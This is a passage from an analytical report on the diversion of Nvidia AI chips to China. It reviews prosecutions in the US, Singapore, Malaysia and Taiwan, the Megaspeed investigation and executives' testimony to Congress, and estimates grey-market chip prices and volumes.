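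The totals measure what a seller handled and give much less information about who received it. The Justice Department refers to Supermicro "customers" in China, so 8,000 or 14,000 chips may have ended up in one data centre or in fifty. Only the Earthmade case includes an official claim about the final owner. An FBI official says that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, but the account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. The papers also don't show whether the machines ran well when they arrived. Nvidia said in a release quoted by AP that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, which would be a bigger problem for a buyer with thousands of chips than for one with a few dozen.

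Prosecutors' figures can be too low or too high. They may choose a low figure that they can prove, as the words "at least" before the $510 million suggest, or include attempted shipments in a headline total, as in the Hao Global case. Guilty pleas resolve some of the uncertainty. Hsu admitted to the smuggling, but the split between shipments that arrived and those that failed remains unpublished. Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw's lawyers have not yet answered the indictment's evidence before a jury, and prosecutors can now call Sun as a witness.

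## Investigations in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Hong Kong

Many of the dealers who took delivery of diverted chips live in Asia, where American prosecutors cannot easily reach them, and authorities there have opened their own cases under different laws. Taiwanese prosecutors say they have traced a batch of current B300 servers to China. Singapore's police and several US agencies are investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company that imported more chips than the Supermicro case probably involved.

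### Sold in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

In one quarter, Nvidia billed 22% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, making Singapore its largest market after the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*. But in February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong compared the 22% with the 1% of chips used in the country and said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

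The gap between Nvidia's billings to Singapore and its shipments there is weak evidence of smuggling. A multinational can run its purchasing from a Singapore office and have the servers delivered to a data centre elsewhere, which is legal and common. The billings are also far larger than anything investigators have alleged. Fortune puts Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 18%, or more than $23 billion of the roughly $130 billion Nvidia earned in the year to January 2025. The servers in Singapore's main fraud case were worth about $390 million, less than 2% of Singapore's share. The dealers' purchases may not appear in the billing figures, because they bought from server makers that had bought the chips from Nvidia earlier.

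Singapore and its neighbours were useful to smugglers more because of the law than because of billing arrangements. Until November 2026, exporters generally needed no US licence to ship advanced chips to an independent company in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A dealer who wanted servers there had to satisfy the server maker about the end user, but no government had to approve the sale in advance.

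### The Singapore fraud case

An anonymous tip-off started the Singapore case. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day: Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia Group, which included a cloud company; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

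The charge was fraud by false representation. Prosecutors now allege that Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying (Singapore Police Force, *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges*, 2026). Li allegedly made two false statements to Supermicro in late 2023. According to *Σιγκαπούρη*, on the Greek site Reporter.gr, he claimed that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and rent them to other businesses.

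Prosecutors may not know where the servers went, but they should not need to prove it, since the alleged crime is lying to the seller. K Shanmugam, then minister for law and home affairs, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that he could not tell whether they had stayed there. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* quotes him as saying "We have no visibility beyond our borders". Officials say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. Shanmugam described the case as unrelated to suspected evasion of US export controls, though The Straits Times links its emergence to an American inquiry into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries.

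The original transactions were worth about $390 million, according to Fortune. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assigns $140 million of this to Li and $250 million to Aperia, and estimates that these sums bought about 5,600 and 10,000 H100s. That is $25,000 per chip, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the server. At the $282,000 that Earthmade paid per eight-chip server in Los Angeles, $390 million would buy about 1,380 servers, or 11,000 chips. Either chip total would make this case larger than any American one except Supermicro, if all the servers held H100s.

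On 13 November 2026, police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies he helped run, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts their total value at just over $100 million. That is about $109,000 per server, well under half the price of an eight-chip H100 machine, so some of the servers must have held fewer chips, older chips or no accelerators. At $25,000 a chip, the money would have covered at most about 4,000 H100s, or roughly 100 per transaction, which is within the range of single shipments in the American cases.

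Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026 (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). In July they charged four companies and brought further fraud and money-laundering charges against the individuals. Wei pleaded not guilty to all charges that month. Prosecutors allege that he put more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house worth about S$55 million, and police have barred him from selling it. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, including Shi and his two companies (Infobae, *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores*, 2026). Shi and his companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The court has not yet tried the charges, and prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of anything.

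### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia is the last confirmed stop for the Singapore servers, and it was also a declared destination in the ALX and Earthmade cases. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". According to Fortune, he set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten data centre rules.

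In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that the requirement took effect immediately. Covering transit was important because goods that change ships in a port without entering the local market often escape normal export paperwork. The permits give Malaysia a record of declared shipments and let it prosecute, under its own law, anyone who skips the declaration. They do much less to stop exporters who describe servers as something else, as American prosecutors allege happened in several cases.

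In November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, now Malaysia's trade minister, said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. He said he would need to know who had done so and see the shipping manifests. Yet if the email quoted in the Earthmade indictment is genuine, at least one Malaysian official had a written admission of diversion more than a year before the permit rule. Johari's statement could still be accurate, because he was speaking of data-centre tenants and the Earthmade goods went to a transshipment company.

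Malaysia's government plans to explain the new American licence requirement to all 117 of the country's approved data-centre projects. Singapore has offered more direct help. Wong says his government tracks how companies use advanced chips in Singapore and will help American officials carry out checks. These measures cover only the 1% of chips that stay in the country, so Singapore would have to rely on its neighbours to monitor the rest.

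### Taiwan's B300 servers

The best-traced batch of current chips comes from a case in Taiwan. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people with illegally exporting B300 servers to China. One defendant worked for Nvidia and two had worked for Supermicro. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the number of servers on each route, which the table converts to chips at the usual eight per server.

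| Alleged route from Taiwan | Servers | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | 400 | Reached China |
| Directly to China | 16 | 128 | Reached China |
| Through Japan, then Hong Kong | 8 | 64 | Reached China |
| Failed attempt | 56 | 448 | Servers still in Taiwan |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 | 74 servers (592 chips) reached China |

Two-thirds of the servers that allegedly reached China went through Indonesia, where independent buyers could then receive such machines without an American licence. The 74 B300 servers that arrived by all three routes, worth about $37 million at current prices, held 592 chips, or about 2,100 H100e. That is more computing power than the 1,776 H100s that reached China through Hao Global, one of the larger American traders. Epoch AI takes the Hao Global figure from Hsu's plea agreement; the Justice Department's announcement of that case does not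 include it.

Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" because he allegedly authorised the release of the B300s. Company staff were supposed to visit the premises of customers who placed larger orders, so an insider's approval was valuable. Some defendants also allegedly set up a company in Japan, created fake websites and falsified information about the buyers. Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of the nine. Nvidia says it will work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations, and Supermicro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees.

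The Supermicro indictment in New York also involved insiders and new chips, but on a much larger scale. Insiders may therefore help a group get the newest generation of chips, but not necessarily thousands of them. The Taiwanese group sought 1,040 chips in all and lost 43% of them. It is hard to infer a success rate from this share because investigators caught the scheme, and the stopped servers may be what exposed it.

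### Hong Kong as consignee and paymaster

The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes since late 2020, so a seller who openly shipped a restricted chip there would need the same licence as for Shanghai. Hong Kong therefore can't serve as a lawful intermediate stop in the same way. In the public cases, the declared buyer is elsewhere, and Hong Kong is where goods arrive late in their journey or where the money comes from. Almost all of this evidence comes from cases that other governments have brought.

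Hong Kong's role in the payments is clearest in the ALX Solutions case. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the Californian company sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, while companies in China and Hong Kong paid for them. Freight forwarders arrange transport for others and have no use for AI servers themselves. When one is listed as the recipient and the payment comes from somewhere else, investigators have good reason to suspect that the stated destination is false.

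One ALX shipment, worth $28.4 million on paper, was supposedly bound for Singapore, but American officials could not find the recipient there. If it consisted entirely of H100s, at $25,000 to $35,000 each, it would have contained about 800 to 1,100 chips. That would make it the largest single lot in any of the small traders' cases, at least four times the size of Earthmade's documented order. The true number may be much lower, because the prosecution also covers other products and Supermicro reportedly supplied ALX with only a little over 200 H100s.

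Hong Kong appears as a consignee in the Taiwanese case, in which eight servers passed through on the way from Japan, and in the Hao Global case, in which the Justice Department lists it among the destinations. A Hong Kong logistics company also allegedly worked with two of the men charged in Operation Gatekeeper. The documented quantities are small, and the public records contain little about who owned the Hong Kong companies or whether they kept any chips. These records are probably better evidence of how Chinese buyers pay than of how many chips they get.

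### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It is the largest suspected front data centre in the public record. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion. Across Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

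About 50,000 chips are therefore missing from Nvidia's catalogue. Epoch AI estimates that four-fifths of them were B200s and that all 50,000 together amount to about 111,000 H100e. But a catalogue of installed machines can leave out chips in storage, on a ship or at a site Nvidia's staff did not visit. Epoch AI counts all 50,000 in its tally of diverted or missing chips, but its statistical model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

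Reuters has since seen records of 110 contracts and other deals, worth $13.3 billion in total, that Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025. They include equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so the total is not the amount spent on chips. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. They include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

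Both sums come to about $3.45 million per system, which is the price of a 72-chip Blackwell rack. Assuming the systems were such racks, the two entries cover 44,000 chips if the smaller order is part of the larger, or 76,000 if the orders are separate. Either total is very large compared with those in the smuggling cases. The orders may have been legal, because Apex was paying for computing power in overseas data centres, which the rules at the time generally allowed. Reuters found nothing in the records showing that hardware reached China or who used the computing power.

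In February 2025, the year after the US investigation began, Singapore's police and customs began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Neither country seems to have told the other about its investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials came to check shipments at Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list the same month.

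US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working for Chinese intelligence and helping China evade the chip controls. These allegations are unproven, and Beijing calls them groundless. In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by her over the declarations, but they warned her and barred her from returning because they believed she had played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Malaysia is investigating the company's local unit.

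On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to anyone on the list, and officials usually refuse. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay. The department also listed Megaspeed's parent Swiftdata, four Malaysian and Thai companies in the same group, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex (The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Officials can list a company without proving a crime in court. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

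### What Nvidia's executives told Congress

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, and on 29 October 2026 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* compares these statements with what he told members of two House committees on 1 December 2026, in a closed session that lasted nearly 12 hours. In his prepared testimony he said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". When questioned, he said he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company and did not know why the sales had stopped.

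Later that day, according to several lawmakers, he admitted for the first time that people had smuggled Nvidia chips into China. The Irish Times, carrying a Financial Times report, says he did not connect the smuggling with Megaspeed.

Lawmakers said Huang had repeatedly named Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, as the person responsible for decisions about Megaspeed and dealings with US officials (The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026)). Teter testified behind closed doors on 2 December that he was not in charge of export compliance. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as concluding that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance.

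The lawmakers disagreed about how much Teter had explained. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Teter knew all the answers and contradicted Huang in several places. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, complained that Teter gave no clear answers about Megaspeed, according to Business Standard's *'Alarming cluelessness'*. Neither transcript was public in the days after the sessions, so these accounts come from politicians, some of whom want tighter chip laws.

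Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smuggled chips had come "from our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department is investigating too. Two days earlier, Huang had told House members that he did not know why sales to Megaspeed had stopped, but he now gave a reason for its no-sale listing. He said data centres often leave computers in their boxes for weeks or months before setup, but when Nvidia's staff went to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, they came to feel that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Teter then put Megaspeed on the list (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

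This makes the October claim much weaker than it sounded. Nvidia may well have counted every chip that Megaspeed had deployed, if "deployed" means installed and running, but it cannot have counted every chip that Megaspeed had bought unless it later checked the remaining boxes. If Huang's account of the boxes is right, some of the 50,000 missing chips may still have been in their packaging when Nvidia made its catalogue. The catalogue would not show the difference between these and any chips that had left the country.

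### What investigators can prove about a front data centre

A front data centre may keep thousands of genuine machines running for paying customers, which makes it harder to investigate than a shell company with an empty office. Investigators can use purchase and import records to determine how many chips it received, and a site visit to count how many are installed on a given day. If fewer are installed than were received, as at Megaspeed, there are grounds for suspicion. Proof requires either accounting for every missing machine or finding a particular one where it should not be.

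Bloomberg came close to finding such a machine in November 2026. A Chinese company had pledged a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The loan papers gave the rack's serial number and its location, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and its former executive. A second company had listed a Blackwell server at the same site. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, in The Straits Times, recounts how the reporters entered the serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it or when, so the route into China remains unknown. The rack's arrival contradicts Jensen Huang's earlier claim that such machines are too big to smuggle. However, it holds only 72 chips, and local media say the site could hold as many as 800,000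 servers.

A government could demand the sales records that Gigabyte withheld, but often only from companies on its own territory. Singapore's police ran into this limit when they tried to compare what companies had declared in Singapore with records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. They asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times for help with Supermicro, whose cooperation they describe as limited, but received little. According to HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February*, the missing records prevented them from settling whether the former executive had committed an offence. Their finding of insufficient evidence therefore gives almost no indication of whether any servers went to China. It is also unclear how much the Supermicro records would have revealed about Megaspeed, since Epoch AI understands that Megaspeed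 bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres.

If Alibaba's subsidiary was renting tens of thousands of chips in Malaysia, Megaspeed had a commercial reason to import them even if it sent none to China. Finding every chip in place would have ruled out smuggling but not necessarily an export violation, because BIS's position is that the older rules already covered a data centre whose computing power went mostly to a company with a Chinese parent. To check who used the computing power, investigators need the data centre's customer contracts and usage logs.

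Cloud companies can also place much larger orders than small traders. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, with help, according to the Financial Times, from its relationship with Alibaba, and could order hundreds of racks at a time without the orders themselves looking odd. Diverting a tenth of the unexplained chips would have supplied about 5,000, most of them from the newest generation then on sale. No public evidence establishes that Megaspeed did this. But a buyer in that position could have obtained several thousand current chips in one scheme if it had billions of dollars and real data centres to house most of the chips it bought.

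## Brokers, online listings and second-hand chips

Once chips leave a small dealer's warehouse or a front data centre, traders in China often sell them openly, because Chinese law does not forbid trade in chips that American law bars exporters from sending there. Reporters have visited shops, asked for prices and sometimes seen contracts. Their accounts show what a customer in Shenzhen could order, how fast and for how much, but most of the numbers come from traders with an interest in making a sale.

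### What sellers told reporters in 2024

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising what they said were Nvidia chips (Semafor, *China's underground AI chip market*, 2024). Its reporters contacted 25 of them, and many sellers dealt in dozens of chips a month. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for about $300,000. These quantities were too small for a technology giant but could have supplied a start-up or a small research institute. The smallest lot was six cards, which a student carried from Singapore to China in his belongings (Shilov, *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*).

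The New York Times reported larger orders a month later. According to Epoch AI, the newspaper counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, Deccan Herald's reprint of the article, describes three traders. One could have chips delivered in two weeks. Another said companies came to him for 200 or 300 chips at a time. The third said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland for $103 million. As evidence, he showed photographs and a message from his supplier.

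The orders of 200 to 300 chips are easy to believe, since Earthmade's documented order was for about 216. The $103 million sale is harder to judge, because photographs and a message can show that servers existed and that two people discussed a price, but not how many chips crossed the border. The Times called the scale of the trade unclear.

The technology news site The Information reported a better-supported deal of similar size, based on procurement documents and interviews with eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and some authorised distributors. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, retells the case. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia, and the chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian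 data centre before going on to China. Few public accounts place so many chips with a single buyer. Epoch AI describes the buyer as a maker of electrical appliances, so it may not have wanted all 2,400 for itself.

Epoch AI's list of deals also includes a broker known as Mike, with 4,800 chips. That makes three traders or brokers who claimed deals of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 chips in 2024, while most of the sellers reporters met dealt in dozens or a few hundred.

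### A billion dollars in three months

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that traders had sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China since the Trump administration stopped H20 sales there in April. The figure came from sales contracts, company filings and people directly involved in the deals, which is stronger evidence than a shopkeeper's word. One seller described a wide choice of chips, and the B200 was most in demand.

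Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* puts the going rate for an eight-chip B200 server at 3 to 3.5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 to 2,400 servers, or 16,000 to 19,000 chips. The trade also included H100s and H200s, so the real number could be higher.

One company, Gate of the Era, had sales of almost $400 million, equivalent to roughly 6,500 to 7,600 B200s, or more than 2,000 a month. A year earlier, many sellers in this market had been handling dozens a month. The reports do not give the number of customers the company had, so they do not show that any one customer bought thousands.

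The Financial Times total of $1 billion probably overlaps with the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in three weeks of the same quarter. At the 50% premium the newspaper reported, those servers would have sold for about $765 million, three-quarters of its total. Either the two figures include many of the same servers or the trade that quarter was well above $1 billion. Epoch AI notes that Supermicro machines were popular with the sellers in the Financial Times report but that nobody has published their share of the $1 billion. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* mentions photographs of crates with Supermicro and Asus logos. Both companies deny knowing how their products reached China, and the Financial Times did not accuse them of involvement.

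The market quietened after Washington said it would license H20 sales again. At least some buyers had been using grey-market chips in place of the slower H20, which they could no longer buy lawfully.

### 132 listings and what they are worth

Grunewald and Fist tried to measure the market by counting advertisements. In late 2024 they ran automated searches of Baidu Tieba, a forum where people also trade goods, and of the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They then checked each result by hand to see whether the seller claimed to offer a restricted chip. They found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards.

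Some sellers on Baidu Tieba also stated how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. The paper derives a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, close to the 98,400 that results from applying these averages to every listing (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). If the paper calculated the total this way, it assumed that sellers who gave no number held as much on average as those who did. That assumption probably inflates the total, because sellers with more stock have more reason to mention it.

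Even the stock stated in a single listing is doubtful. A stock of 1,200 chips is 150 servers, worth about $45 million at the price the Wall Street Journal heard in 2024. Few people who advertise on an internet forum are likely to hold that much stock. Many are probably brokers advertising what a supplier has told them they could get. If ten brokers advertise the same supplier's 1,200 chips, adding up the listings gives 12,000. Grunewald and Fist warn that some offers are also likely to be frauds or counterfeits, and they call their own stock data "patchy and likely unreliable".

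Their count could also be too low. They think larger sales would seldom appear on such sites, because a big buyer would get a lower price and more reliable delivery by negotiating with a supplier further up the chain. So the listings are decent evidence that anyone in China could find a seller, but they are a poor guide to how many chips the seller had.

Public tenders are more solid evidence. Chinese universities and research institutes publish many of their purchases, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that they were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips in November 2026. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in such contracts between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. An earlier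 C4ADS study covering several years found $6.48 million worth. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document, so it missed any that a contract described only as part of a server. The 56 chips were real purchases and would fit in seven servers. They cost about $30,000 each, close to an ordinary price for an H100.

### Price per chip and the premium

Comparing Chinese prices with ordinary ones requires care because a "price per chip" may or may not include the rest of the server. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, and it values the 2,000 chips in the $103 million sale at about $50 million from the maker. That is only $25,000 a chip, so Earthmade's price of $282,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip, is a fairer benchmark. The three large deals of 2024 were about 35% to 45% above Earthmade's price, while the $300,000 server that the Wall Street Journal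 heard about was only 6% above it.

Each price per chip in the table includes a share of the server's cost. The prices outside China are what a buyer in the United States or another unrestricted country would have paid at about the same time.

| Date | Goods | Price in China | Per chip | Server price outside China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Eight-chip server, probably H100 | About $300,000 | $37,500 | About $282,000 | 1.1 |
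| 2024 | Three deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips | $103 million to $230 million | $48,000 to $51,500 | About $282,000 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| July 2025 | B200 server | $420,000 to $490,000 | $52,500 to $61,000 | About $280,000 to $330,000 | 1.5 |
| Around the start of 2026 | B300 server | About $550,000 | $69,000 | $500,000 to $600,000 | About 1 |
| April 2026 | B300 server | About $1 million | $125,000 | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
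| October 2026 | B300 server | $2.8 million | $350,000 | About $600,000 | 4.7 |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3 million to $3.4 million | $375,000 to $425,000 | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 7 |

In April 2026, four industry sources told Reuters that a B300 server in China cost about 7 million yuan, nearly double the earlier price (The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*). Chip traders told the Financial Times that the price was more than 8 million yuan, up from about 4 million six months before. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which relays the Financial Times interviews, gives an American price of about $400,000, lower than in the other reports. If that is right, the premium over the American price at the start of the year was closer to 40% than to zero.

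In the autumn, the Financial Times reported a price of $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The Washington Post then visited Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, where traders asked for $3 million to $3.4 million. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the mark-up at five to six times the US price.

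Reporters in 2026 asked mainly about the B300, and the last well-documented price for a B200 server is from July 2025. The B200 has about two-thirds of the B300's computing power. If Shenzhen sellers priced the two in proportion to computing power, a B200 server would have cost about $2 million to $2.2 million in November 2026.

A small premium suggests that smugglers could roughly meet demand. They seem to have done so in mid-2024, when buyers waited only weeks, and again around the start of 2026. Prices since then suggest that supply has fallen far behind demand. Reuters' sources blamed a crackdown on smuggling and strong orders from Chinese technology companies. The Financial Times also cited a Chinese customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved for sale, which closed the legal alternative. Traders in Shenzhen also mentioned uncertainty about who would run Nvidia, whose chief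 executive, Jensen Huang, left on 12 November and returned on 23 November.

The November prices are asking prices, and there is some reason to doubt that many buyers paid them. One trader quoted his price to the Post only after phoning suppliers. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of the report, adds that traders keep the machines in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them only after a customer has prepaid. According to *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, the reporters saw gaming and workstation cards but could not confirm that anyone had B300 servers. A trader surnamed Wu, who said the price had been $2 million two months earlier, complained that demand disappears once prices pass a certain point.

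Rental prices support him. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Renting one out all year would bring in about $63,000, so a chip bought in Shenzhen for $375,000 or more would take about six years to earn back its price, before electricity. At the American price, it would take little more than a year. Customers inside China may pay higher rents, but only a buyer with a pressing need and no other source would pay the Shenzhen price.

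### What 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips would cost

The totals below are the price per chip multiplied by the number of chips, and they exclude networking, buildings and power. A buyer who wants 100 B300s has to buy 13 eight-chip servers, which hold 104 chips.

| Goods and source | Per chip | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, ordinary price outside China, late 2026 | $62,500 to $75,000 | $6.3 million to $7.5 million | $63 million to $75 million | $630 million to $750 million |
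| B300, Chinese grey market, April 2026 | $125,000 | $12.5 million | $125 million | $1.25 billion |
| B300, Chinese grey market, November 2026 | $375,000 to $425,000 | $38 million to $43 million | $375 million to $425 million | $3.8 billion to $4.3 billion |
| H100, large broker deals, 2024 | About $50,000 | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Used A100, China, 2026 | About $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |

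A medium-sized company could afford a hundred chips at any of these prices. A thousand B300s at the November price would cost more than the $300 million that prosecutors attribute to Earthmade. The B300 figure in the last column is mostly hypothetical, because there is no sign that any Shenzhen trader holds 1,250 B300 servers, and an order of that size would itself drive up the price. A large buyer could also negotiate a lower price by going directly to the brokers' suppliers, as Grunewald and Fist suppose.

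The Shenzhen market is open to foreigners. One vendor told the Post that Russians and Iranians had bought Nvidia chips from him for four or five years. But a foreign buyer would pay prices that reflect how hard it is to get chips into China. Anyone who could buy the same server in a third country at the ordinary price would save more than $2 million per server.

### Used A100s and H100s

A dealer needs a licence to sell a used H100 to Russia, just as Nvidia would, but can lawfully resell one where no licence is required. Sellers of used chips are mostly refurbishers, contractors that clear out old data-centre equipment, and cloud companies that bought too much hardware or are closing. They tend to offer single cards or a few servers, since an owner rarely retires hundreds of matching machines at once.

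The biggest owners of H100s have so far had little reason to sell them. Large cloud companies typically plan to run a server for five or six years, and the oldest H100 machines date from 2022 and 2023. The A100, which came out in 2020, is only now reaching that age. When these companies retire servers, they usually destroy the storage drives, which may hold customers' data, and reuse, resell or scrap the rest. They do not publish how many accelerators they resell.

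Smaller operators sell sooner if the price is high enough. In April 2025 some Chinese data centres were removing RTX 4090D gaming cards, refurbishing them and selling them for about $2,700 to $5,500 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. Fewer than a fifth of the machines in such centres were in use, and selling the cards raised cash immediately, while renting them out would have taken three to five years to recover their cost. The cards fit ordinary computers, so they have many more potential buyers than an eight-chip H100 server.

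The clearest 2026 price for older accelerators comes from China. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that A100 servers were selling there for up to 600,000 yuan, about $82,000, roughly three times as much as in late 2025. That is about $10,000 a chip if each server held eight. Although the headline calls it a black market, some of these machines may have entered China lawfully before the controls began in October 2022. Per unit of computing power, they were not much cheaper than new smuggled machines. An A100 server at $82,000 works out at about $33,000 per H100e, compared with about $39,000 for a B300 server at the $1.1 million given in the same report.

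Dealers elsewhere usually quote prices privately, so public figures for used H100s are incomplete. The price of new chips sets a rough ceiling on used prices. At the ordinary price, a B300 server costs about $18,000 to $21,000 per H100e, so a buyer who can get B300s has little reason to pay more than that for a used H100 and its share of a server. A buyer who cannot get B300s, or who has only a few free slots in ordinary servers, might pay more.

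Buyers of used machines also lose some protection. Server makers' warranties commonly last about three years, so most A100s and the earliest H100s are out of warranty even for their first owners. On newer machines, the maker might not transfer the remaining cover to a second owner. Nvidia provides no support for smuggled goods and has called building data centres from them "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". An owner of 1,000 servers needs a steady supply of spare parts, while a buyer with 13 can keep one server to take parts from.

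### Surplus B300s after the November rule

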